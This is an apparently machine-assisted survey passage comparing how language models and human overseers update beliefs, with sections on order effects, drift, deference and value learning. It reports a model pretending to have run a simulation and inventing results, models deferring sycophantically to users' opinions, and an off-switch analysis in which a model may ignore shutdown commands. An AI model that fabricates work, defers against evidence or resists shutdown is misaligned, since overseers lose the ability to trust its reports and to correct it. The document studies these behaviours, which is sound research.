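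If the 25 facts on each side cancelled exactly, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and Bayes' rule would leave the prior at 96%, not 74%. The system estimates a belief by asking the model many times whether the hypothesis is true and counting the answers. It then pools the answers from before and after the evidence, so a prior near 100% and an even split afterwards give about 74%.

But the supporting and opposing facts might not cancel out. Suppose that 90% of relevant facts would support the hypothesis if it were true, and 50% would if it were false. An even split would then count against the hypothesis by more than 100 billion to 1. Nobody can say what the right posterior was without knowing the likelihoods. The estimate of the prior may also be too high, because Agarwal and colleagues later noticed that a model with only a moderate leaning can answer "true" nearly every time. The test is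 a reason to check whether a model uses its prior, but it covered only one hypothesis and one old model, so it cannot show that models generally fail to use their priors.

### Exact answers with reasoning and code

Filbry and colleagues compared the same models with and without room to calculate, on two tasks where the correct posterior is known. One is 20 Questions, in which the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal. After each answer, it rates how well every candidate fits all the answers so far. The researchers also ask the model how it would answer each question if it were thinking of each animal, and use those replies to calculate what its ratings should have been.

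Suppose the model gives an otter a 95% chance of a "yes" to "Does it swim?" and a 99% chance of a "yes" to "Does it have fur?", and gives a penguin 98% and 5%. If both answers are "yes", its ratings should favour the otter by about 19 to 1. The task tests only whether the model's beliefs are consistent with one another, so its beliefs about otters and penguins could be wrong without affecting its score.

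The other task, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins so that models cannot rely on knowledge from their training data. The prompt specifies a prior probability for each protein, the distribution of its hidden properties, and how each experiment's result depends on those properties. The model chooses experiments, sees the results, and gives a posterior.

Without reasoning, all five models tested did badly on both tasks. Their posteriors departed from the correct ones after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program did when it chose its own experiments.

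In one simple ProteinWorld case, four proteins start with equal probabilities and an experiment measures a property at −1.47. Two of the proteins almost never produce that value. Of the other two, Xylocorein produces values around −0.78 and Nebulase around 0.94. Given their spreads, the result is about 29 times more probable for Xylocorein, so Xylocorein's posterior probability should be 96.7%. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave it 64.3%, as though the likelihood ratio were less than 2 to 1. With reasoning, the model wrote out the calculation and gave 96.7%.

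This improvement was general. The three newer models also ran with reasoning, and in the simple version of ProteinWorld their posteriors were close to exact however many experiments they had seen. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic slips. On 20 Questions, the best of these models stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The models often wrote thousands of extra words rechecking answers that were already right.

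Written reasoning was not enough for a harder version of ProteinWorld, in which the hidden properties affect one another and no formula gives the likelihood. The usual solution is to run a simulation that draws many random values for the hidden properties and averages the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method but had no way to run it. In one case, it wrote as though it had run a simulation and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it approximated instead and ruled out two proteins that were still quite probable. When they let it run code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein.

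| Protein | Pretended simulation | Approximation | Code | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

The approximation is especially dangerous because a party that updates by Bayes' rule can never raise a probability it has mistakenly set to zero. The invented simulation is a different problem. An overseer who reads only the explanation would see a sound method and a precise result, so the overseer should ask for the program and its output. Gemma did not invent a simulation in the same situation, so not all reasoning models have this fault.

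These results weaken the case for systems that keep a model's beliefs outside the model. In 20 Questions, one such system, BED-LLM, asks the model only for the answer to each question for each animal, and a separate program combines the replies. Filbry and colleagues found that three newer models with reasoning did about as well at the game when they were given a simple prompt and left to do the whole job themselves.

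However, ProteinWorld tests calculation rather than agreement. The prompt supplies the prior and everything needed to work out the likelihoods, so anyone who calculates correctly will reach the same posterior. In the software example, the overseer and the model are not given an agreed probability that the fix works or an agreed rate at which bad fixes pass.

### When the order of the evidence matters

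Language models often change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order, even when the order means nothing. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) traces this effect to positional encoding, the part of the network that marks where each word stands in the prompt.

They argue that order effects do not show that a model is simply non-Bayesian. Each ordering worsens the logarithmic score by a measurable amount, and averaging a model's predictions over many orderings recovers part of the loss. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 50%, and a model predicts 36% after reading a record in one order and 64% after reading it in reverse. Each prediction is off by 14 percentage points, but their average is correct. An overseer can therefore give separate runs the same evidence in different orders and average their answers.

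The figures of 36% and 64% come from a pattern Gupta and colleagues found in coin-toss experiments. They showed models 100 tosses from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. The models' predictions followed Bayesian updates fairly closely once the researchers assumed that each new toss multiplies the weight of everything before it by a constant factor. The best-fitting factor was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-trained version. An ordinary Bayesian who treats the tosses as exchangeable would have a factor of 1.

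With a factor of 0.88 and no initial leaning, five heads followed by five tails lead the model to predict heads with 36% probability, while the reverse order leads to 64%. Even a long record counts for no more than about eight tosses, or about two with a factor of 0.47. If the coin is fair, the model's predictions will therefore keep straying from 50%, typically by about 13 percentage points with a factor of 0.88 and 30 with a factor of 0.47.

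Two models that discount old tosses in the same way would soon agree with each other, because they would discount their priors as well. But an overseer who counts every toss equally would never reach lasting agreement with them. With more data, the overseer's estimate would get closer to the true rate, while the models' estimates would keep shifting with the last few results.

Discounting older tosses is not necessarily a mistake, however. The coin in this experiment did change, and a Bayesian who thought a change was possible would also give recent tosses more weight. The overseer and the model would then update in the same way but consider different hypotheses. The low discount factors for some models still seem hard to justify, since two or three tosses provide very little evidence about any coin.

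Earlier material can also affect a model's judgment when it contains no evidence about the matter. Temkit (*AMEL*, 2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, forum comments and meals. Each item appeared either alone or after a series of verdicts on other items, mostly "yes" or mostly "no". On average, the history shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points in the direction of the more common earlier verdict. The effect was about twice as large for items on which the model was already uncertain.

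Temkit found the same shift after five lopsided verdicts as after fifty, regardless of where they appeared in the conversation. A Bayesian reviewer might reasonably infer from a run of bad code that the next piece from the same team is also likely to be bad, but would give fifty verdicts more weight than five.

The size of the effect is uncertain because about 7% of the replies were not clearly a "yes" or a "no". If all of them had gone against the effect, it would have been about a seventh as large. Temkit's remedy, judging each item in a fresh conversation, is easy to apply whatever the size of the effect. It conflicts with the advice to keep earlier answers in view for coherence, but an overseer can do both by carrying over only the answers relevant to the current question.

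### Beliefs that drift without new evidence

Another test uses the martingale property, under which a party cannot expect its own probability to move in a particular direction. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) applied it by having models continue a series of random results, with each prediction added to the prompt before the next. A model's own predictions contain no new information about the source of the data, so its average forecast should not drift. For yes-or-no results, most models passed over short continuations but failed over longer ones. For results drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

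*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the method to multiple-choice questions. It reads the model's probability for each option directly and tracks how it changes as the model's own answers accumulate in the prompt. The probabilities drifted at first, then settled after enough repetitions. Starting the prompt with a sample answer made them settle sooner, and additional training that penalised early drift also helped. The paper reports that both changes made the models more coherent without making them less accurate. An overseer who asks only once may therefore get a probability that would change after a few repetitions, though even a settled probability can be wrong.

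Reasoning could also cause drift if a model used it to defend its first impression. *Martingale Score* (2025) treats the belief at the start of a model's written reasoning as the prior and the belief at the end as the posterior. If beliefs that start above 50% tend to rise and those that start below 50% tend to fall, the prior predicts the change. The paper calls this "belief entrenchment".

Such a drift could be entrenchment, or the model could be correcting first answers that were too cautious. An overseer can tell which by checking whether the final probabilities match outcomes better than the first ones did.

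### Training a model to update

Developers can also train a model to update better. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a model recommends flights to a user over five rounds. Each round offers three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model recommends one, then sees which the user prefers. Each feature can matter to the user in one of five ways, so there are about 625 possible sets of preferences. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

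A small Bayesian program can solve this task exactly. It keeps a probability for every set of preferences, updates these probabilities after each choice the user makes, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a model to imitate the program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another copy to give the user's true choice.

Training the model to imitate the program worked better than training it on true choices. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, retested both copies of Gemma 2 9B. The copy trained on the program matched the program's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on true choices. The original model did little better than chance (33%). Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant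 difference to either trained copy.

A model learns more from a program's guesses than from correct answers because, in an early round, the user's choice depends on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred. Training on that choice rewards lucky guesses, while the program's recommendation shows what the evidence so far supports. The comparison somewhat favours the copy trained on the program's guesses, because success is measured by agreement with that program.

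Tsvilodub and colleagues also examined whether the models hold something like the program's beliefs or only imitate its behaviour. They could read an approximation of the program's probabilities from the middle layers of both trained copies. When they replaced that pattern with one for a different set of preferences, the recommendations of the copy trained on the program usually changed as Bayes' rule would require. It scored 0.77 on their measure of this, while the other copy scored 0.52, close to chance.

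They then fed each network's internal beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the program rose from 84% to 86% for the copy trained on the program, and from 69% to 78% for the copy trained on true choices. The first copy was therefore already using its beliefs nearly as well as possible, and most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves. The second held useful information that it did not use.

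Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can apply the skill in new domains. However, the program they learn to imitate also has its own prior over preferences, and it assumes that users always choose the best flight according to the four listed features. If a user is loyal to one airline, the program can only attribute those choices to price, time or stops, and a model that imitates it may do the same. Developers who train a model on such a program should therefore check its assumptions as carefully as its arithmetic.

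### What correct updating leaves in dispute

An overseer and a model can disagree because they have different priors or likelihoods, consider different hypotheses, or update differently. Reasoning and code can remove most of the model's errors in updating within one conversation if someone has stated the prior and the likelihoods. Filbry and colleagues showed this with models smaller or older than the strongest available in late 2026, so calculation is unlikely to be the main obstacle for newer ones. The model's beliefs will still differ between conversations unless someone keeps a record of them.

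A model that calculates probabilities better can still fail to consider the right hypothesis. In 20 Questions, Filbry and colleagues had to depart from Bayes' rule by letting the model add new animals after each answer, because any animal missing from its first list would otherwise have kept a probability of zero. If neither the overseer nor the model had considered that a fix might only hide the crash, they would need a similar step to discover it.

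Nor does better calculation settle the prior or the likelihoods, but it can show how much each contributes to a dispute. Suppose that the two parties to the software example differ on both: their priors are 1% and 99%, and only the overseer thinks that the five tests repeat one another. A model that calculates reliably can work out every combination:

| | Tests repeat one another (4 to 1) | Tests are independent (1,024 to 1) |
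|---|---|---|
| Prior of 1% | 3.9% (overseer) | 91.2% |
| Prior of 99% | 99.75% | 99.999% (model) |

If the overseer accepted either the model's prior or its view of the tests, the overseer's probability would rise above 90%. The model's probability would fall below 90% only if it revised both. The overseer can read the code to see whether the tests overlap, and check the priors against the record of earlier fixes. If the tests do overlap but 99% of similar fixes have worked, the probability that this fix works is 99.75%, and the overseer should release it unless even a 0.25% chance of failure is unacceptable.

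## Do people and models respond alike to the same material?

A human overseer may not apply Bayes' rule exactly, even if the model does. The two can then start with the same prior and likelihoods, read the same log, and still disagree.

### How people depart from Bayes' rule

The psychologist Ward Edwards described the classic case in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). One bag of poker chips is 70% red and another is 30% red. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. The surplus of four red chips favours the mostly red bag by about 30 to 1, so the probability that the experimenter picked that bag is 97%. Most people put it between 70% and 80%. A surplus of one red chip would have been enough to justify 70%.

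In a 2019 review of errors in probabilistic reasoning, Daniel Benjamin concludes that people usually infer too little from evidence, especially when the evidence is strong. But people sometimes infer too much from a weak signal, and they often give too little weight to the prior, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

A formula named after the economist David Grether covers both kinds of error. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use a version that amounts to

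posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' rule sets both α and β to 1. A β below 1 underweights the evidence, and an α below 1 underweights the prior. These errors can shift the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose an overseer gives a software fix a 1% chance of working and then sees it pass a test that favours "it works" by 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives 3.9%. With α and β both at 0.5, the overseer's estimate rises to 17%, because underweighting the low prior raises it more than underweighting the test lowers it.

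### Coming apart and meeting again

Suppose the overseer and the model both start at 10% and accept the same likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. The model updates exactly. The overseer uses the prior correctly but has a β of 0.5, so treats each pass as favouring the fix by only 2 to 1.

| Tests passed | Overseer's probability | Model's probability | Gap (percentage points) | Model's odds divided by overseer's |
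|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 18.2% | 30.8% | 12.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 47.1% | 87.7% | 40.6 | 8 |
| 5 | 78.0% | 99.1% | 21.1 | 32 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 99.999% | 0.9 | 1,024 |

Shared evidence first creates this disagreement and then removes it. Someone who saw only the third test would probably guess that the two started with different priors. Their odds keep moving apart, which would not happen with two exact updaters, but their probabilities converge because both approach 100%.

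They would not converge if the overseer also neglected the prior at every step. With α and β both at 0.5 and each posterior serving as the next prior, an unbroken run of passes would move the overseer's estimate towards 80% and no further, because each update also discounts the earlier tests.

Whether evidence arrives all at once or gradually can matter too. Cheng and colleagues describe another form of under-reaction, in which a person ends somewhere between the prior and the correct posterior. An overseer who always moves only halfway to the correct posterior goes from 10% to 55% after reading ten passes in one report. The same overseer reaches about 98% by reading the results one at a time and updating after each, so an overseer with this habit should read the log as it grows.

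### Arguments that changed someone's mind

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares models with people directly, using replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The researchers paired replies that had earned a delta with replies to the same post that had not, which gave 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts. Eight models then played the original poster and judged, one reply at a time, whether it had changed their view.

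Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 matched the posters 59% of the time. A coin toss would match them 50% of the time, since half of the replies had earned a delta.

The models made similar numbers of errors but different kinds. Three were resistant, meaning that they mostly erred by rejecting replies that had persuaded the poster. Four, including GPT-5.5, were receptive and mostly erred the other way, and one was neutral. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply the following for one model of each kind:

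| Model | Accepted replies that had persuaded the poster | Accepted replies that had not |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (resistant) | 38% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (neutral) | 57% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (receptive) | 84% | 75% |

Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. Replies that introduced new vocabulary were more persuasive to people but less so to models, which favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional appeals persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, although only about 60 of the roughly 6,000 replies were purely emotional. Whether the post made a claim about facts, values or policy made no measurable difference.

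These tendencies depend on the role a model is given. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight became resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of replies when playing the poster, but as an observer it predicted that about 20% would succeed. An overseer who wants to know how a model responds to an argument therefore needs to test it in the role it will actually have.

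The low agreement is a good reason not to use a model as a stand-in for a particular overseer, but it is weaker evidence that people as a group weigh arguments differently from models. Each label records how one person reacted, and the models knew nothing about that person beyond the post. Another person asked to play the poster, given the same post, might also have done little better than chance, and the study has no such comparison. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, as one would expect if the posters' reactions depended on personal histories that no outsider could see. Some posters may also have changed their minds later in the thread, which would make a reply look less persuasive than it was.

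### Evidence in a courtroom order

Cheng and colleagues studied a longer sequence, dividing transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into separate pieces of evidence and revealing them over three rounds. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, acted as the court and decided after each round whether to convict. One condition presented the evidence most favourable to conviction first, and the other reversed the order.

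All the models convicted more often when the prosecution's strongest evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. The order should not have mattered, because both versions of the court had seen all the evidence by the end. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models discounted later, weaker evidence that contradicted an earlier commitment, and they compare this to motivated updating in people.

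Only the final round is a clean test of that conclusion. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases in one order and 22% in the other, but it had seen different evidence in each, so Bayes' rule would also produce a difference. The experiment shows that models depart from Bayes' rule in a direction familiar from research on people. Because people did not do the task in the same two orders, it does not show that models and people depart by the same amount.

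The study also used real verdicts from 446 court sessions covering 56,623 cases. The researchers estimated α and β for each session and put them in the prompt. The stronger models then matched the actual verdicts roughly 5 to 9% more often than when the prompt described a judge's character in words. Large models can also under-react when instructed to. When GPT-5 was instructed to stay close to a reference belief, its first-round conviction rate in the prosecution's order fell from 87% to 26%. A model given its overseer's α and β might therefore be able to predict a gap like the one in the table and warn that it would be temporary.

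### Experts and models reading the same proposals

Members of the public arguing on Reddit may be a poor guide to how a trained overseer would judge technical work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models share the judgment of AI safety researchers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

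The test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with the label 77% of the time. Models ranged from about 41% to 60%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was narrowly above chance, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing.

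Some of the models' errors have little to do with research judgment. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave proposals too much credit for closely answering the question that prompted them, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, though this was tested on only 18 pairs.

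The experts' agreement with one another also depended on which judgments were counted. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues found that discussion did not raise this figure, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among the strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%. The rest of the improvement, to 77%, came from choosing pairs with a large difference in score. The 77% therefore describes the clearest cases, and on an ordinary pair an overseer would probably disagree with a colleague nearly as often as with a model. A reader who commented on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side could form a considered opinion in that time.

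Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test cannot show who was right. Where results are available, models can do better than experts. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts with less than half the computing for experiments, although the margin is uncertain (a multiplier of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). So a model can have different preferences from experts and still be good at research.

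*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found differences between people and models that started from the same literature. The study gave six models the papers available in 2025 in four research areas and compared the models' proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The proposals matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far short of matching their concrete approaches.

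### Agreement that the evidence did not produce

The opposite problem is agreement that only appears to come from evidence. Suppose the model gives a fix an 80% chance of working, and the overseer mentions expecting it to fail. They read an uninformative log together, and the model's stated estimate falls to 56%. The gap has narrowed only because the model moved its stated belief towards the overseer's.

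Such a shift is not always wrong, since an opinion can be evidence. In BASIL, Atwell and colleagues tried to separate learning from an opinion from deferring to it by asking for the same probability in three ways. One prompt gave the evidence alone. Another added that a named third party believed a particular outcome would occur, and the last replaced the name with "I". If the model learns equally from either person's opinion, any further shift towards the user's view when the name becomes "I" is deference.

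They tested six mostly small or older models on predicting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. All six moved significantly further towards an opinion when it was the user's. Converting the reported changes in log odds gives these typical effects:

| Model | Odds multiplied by, when a third party holds the opinion | Odds multiplied again by, when the user holds it instead |
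|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.96 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

The two Llama models followed the user's opinion and practically ignored a stranger's. GPT-4o-mini responded mostly to the presence of an opinion, whoever held it. The fall from 80% to 56% in the example matches the smallest model's total shift. Claude Haiku 4.5's total shift would have lowered the 80% only to about 77%.

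The control is imperfect. A model might reasonably assume that a user knows more about the case than a stranger with a common first name, in which case part of the extra movement would be rational. But mentioning a third party's view may also hint at what the user thinks, which would make deference look smaller than it is.

Atwell and colleagues also measured whether the user's opinion moved models further from the posterior implied by the models' own priors and likelihoods. It did when a model had already moved too far towards the user's answer, and it usually brought the model closer when the model had not moved far enough. This is largely arithmetic, because a push in one direction worsens an overshoot and reduces a shortfall. However, a deferential model can arrive at the correct probability because its overseer happened to lean the right way, and checking only the final probability would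 not reveal this.

Training reduced the deference, but in one case it mostly extended it to third parties. After the researchers trained the smallest Llama model to give answers consistent with its own priors and likelihoods, the extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 3.20 to 1.13, while the effect of a third party's opinion rose from nearly zero to 1.93.

Models can defer to users even on settled facts. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and found that answers followed the prompt's framing even on factual questions. But half of the prompts explicitly told the model to support or challenge the user's view, and a model can follow such an instruction without changing its belief.

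Two copies of a model can also converge without either persuading the other. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, assigned opinions to pairs of agents running on the same model and had them argue for five rounds. For five of the six models tested, the agents' opinions moved closer together, usually within a round or two. In most models, the strongest influence on an agent's opinion was the position the model favoured when asked alone, followed by the other agent's opinion. An overseer should therefore not count agreement between two copies of a model as independent confirmation.

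An overseer can guard against false agreement by giving the log to a separate run of the model without including the overseer's opinion. The difference between that run's probability and the probability from a run given the opinion measures the opinion's influence. Repeating the comparison with the opposite opinion, and with each opinion attributed to someone else, would show how much of that influence depends on who holds the opinion.

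### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons can show whether an overseer and a model would eventually agree. The ChangeMyView study includes people's reactions but not their priors or likelihoods. BASIL measures priors and likelihoods only for models, and TASTE records judgments of fixed texts, with no further evidence provided. The flight-recommendation task described earlier comes closer to testing this, but it lasted only five rounds. Atwell and colleagues, citing this work, report that models' updates departed further from Bayes' rule than people's did.

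In a better experiment, researchers would ask each person, and a fresh run of a model, for a prior and for the probability of each possible result under each hypothesis. Both would then see the same fifty or hundred results, one at a time, and give a new probability after each, without seeing the other's answers. The researchers could calculate what each party should believe given its own prior and likelihoods, and divide any gap between the parties into the parts due to priors, likelihoods and faulty updating. A second group could see the other party's answers, so that the researchers could measure how much each side defers to the other.

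The series has to be long because under-reaction and a lasting difference in likelihoods can look the same at first. In the example with equal priors, the gap was 41 points after three tests and less than one point after ten. If the overseer had instead thought that the tests repeated one another, both parties would have moved to 30.8% after the first pass, and the overseer would have stayed there however many more tests the fix passed.

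## Can a model learn a person's values when their beliefs about the world differ?

The disagreements so far have been about facts, such as whether a fix works. A model that acts for someone also needs to know what that person wants, which test logs don't show. Value learning means inferring this from the person's choices, ratings or statements. But a choice depends on the person's beliefs as well as their values, so a model that is wrong about the beliefs can draw the wrong conclusion about the values.

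### Learning from choices

The standard method for learning a person's values from their behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain what the person does. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. The method requires an assumption about how people choose, usually that they take the best available action all or most of the time.

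Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has to learn what the human wants. The game assumes a common prior, since "both actors know a prior distribution over possible reward functions". Both players also see the current state of the world and, in the analysis, share the same account of how actions change it, so the human is never mistaken about the world.

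Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human gains by teaching. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would conclude that staples matter more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

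The lesson works because the robot has an accurate model of how the human chooses what to show it. In simulations with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that did the task as well as possible.

### Why uncertainty could keep a model open to correction

A model that is unsure what its overseer wants has a reason to listen to them. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) treats shutdown as a cooperative game in which the model has this uncertainty. Suppose a model thinks a plan is 60% likely to be worth 10 to the overseer and 40% likely to be worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Letting an overseer who is always right decide has an expected value of 6, because the plan goes ahead only if it is good. An order to stop is then evidence that the plan is bad, so the model should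 obey it and learn from it.

The benefit of deferring comes entirely from what the overseer knows. If the overseer makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, deferring is worth 5.5. If the overseer is wrong 40% of the time, deferring is worth 2, the same as going ahead without asking. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that a model of this kind may ignore a shutdown command when the overseer is likely to choose badly.

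*The Off-Switch Game* finds that a robot produces less value when it is more uncertain than necessary. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a balance between good performance and confidence that people will be able to shut the system down.

### The garden and the car park

False beliefs can spoil this kind of learning even when the person's values are simple. Suppose the left door leads to a car park and the right door leads to a garden. A person who likes gardens is 90% sure that the garden is behind the left door. The person asks the model for the left door three times before either door opens.

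The model knows that the left door leads to a car park and the right door to a garden. It expects people to ask, nine times in ten, for the door they believe leads to the place they prefer. If it also assumes that the person knows what is behind each door, it will treat each request for the left door as nine times as probable from someone who prefers car parks as from someone who prefers gardens. After three such requests, the evidence favours a preference for car parks by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1.

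A more careful model allows a 20% chance that the person has mixed up the doors. Two explanations then fit the requests equally well: the person likes gardens and is misinformed, or likes car parks and is informed. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so further requests cannot change their relative probability.

| Requests for "left" | Probability of "likes gardens" if the model assumes the person knows | If it allows for a mistake | If it allows for a mistake but starts at 50% |
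|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 1 | 68% | 87% | 26% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 83% | 20% |
| 10 | under 0.000001% | 83% | 20% |

The model that assumes the person is informed becomes certain of the wrong answer. The other two stop learning after a few requests, one at 83% and the other at 20%, and they differ only because they have different priors about what people like. This evidence does not identify the person's values.

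Imitative generalization would remove the mismatch by giving the model the person's prior, but it would also give the model the person's mistake about the doors.

### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

People also reason badly, which makes the problem more general. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The model sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts.

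Armstrong and Mindermann show that any behaviour can be explained by any reward function, given a suitable planner, meaning the process that turns what a person wants into what they do. Someone who always walks to the garden may love gardens and plan well, or hate gardens and plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what they want. Watching the person for longer does not help, because the result holds even if the model can already predict everything they will do.

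Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably identify their values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and planner. Reversing both leaves behaviour unchanged and adds only a few instructions, so the explanation that the person hates gardens is about as simple as the explanation that they love them. Some of the simplest explanations are useless. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, so nothing they do counts as a mistake.

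They argue that a sensible account of a person is longer than these because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, it must include the fact that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and also explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The rest depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation the shortest.

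People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" that cannot be learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A language model has been trained on many human judgments about wants and mistakes. That probably makes the extreme explanations less dangerous in practice, but developers are still making an assumption when they have the model trust those judgments.

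### Small errors in the account of how people choose

Developers might supply such an assumption and get it slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the usual assumptions can tolerate. If the model assumes that people always choose the best action, any error in that assumption can lead to wrong conclusions about their values. Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more probable, tolerates more error. With it, the model still identifies the best course of action if the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. The person at the doors fails this condition because, by the model's map, they usually choose the worse door.

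None of the standard assumptions is robust to a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct account to give nearly correct results, but their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this is not guaranteed. They measured the error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1. However small the mistake in the account, they could not guarantee an error below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions.

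This can happen when large rewards cancel out. Suppose a person can stay put or take a gamble, and stays put. The model thinks the gamble has a 50% chance of success. One reward function that fits this choice gives 1 for staying put, 1,000 for winning the gamble and −1,000 for losing it, since the gamble is then worth 0 on average. If the true chance of success is 50.1%, the same reward function makes the gamble worth 2, so a model that used it would gamble on the person's behalf. But the person may have liked staying put and cared nothing for the gamble.

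The theorem concerns the worst case, and few people have values like these. Skalse and Abate suggest that considering only some reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is among them. They also recommend checking learned reward functions carefully and combining data about people's choices with other kinds of data. The theorem is a reason not to trust a learned reward function just because the assumptions behind it look nearly right.

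### Which choices separate goals from beliefs

Developers often show people two short clips of a system's behaviour and ask which is better. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three accounts of how people answer. In the paper's example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid and loses 1 point for each step. One clip shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps that bring the robot closer to the treasure. The person prefers the first clip because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right.

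| Account of the choice | How it scores a clip | What the model concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Rewards during the clip | The shorter clip is better, whatever the person believes |
| Cumulative advantage | How good each step was compared with the best possible step | The left edge must be rewarding in itself |
| Bootstrapped return | Rewards during the clip, plus what the person expects to follow | The person expects good things to follow from the left edge |

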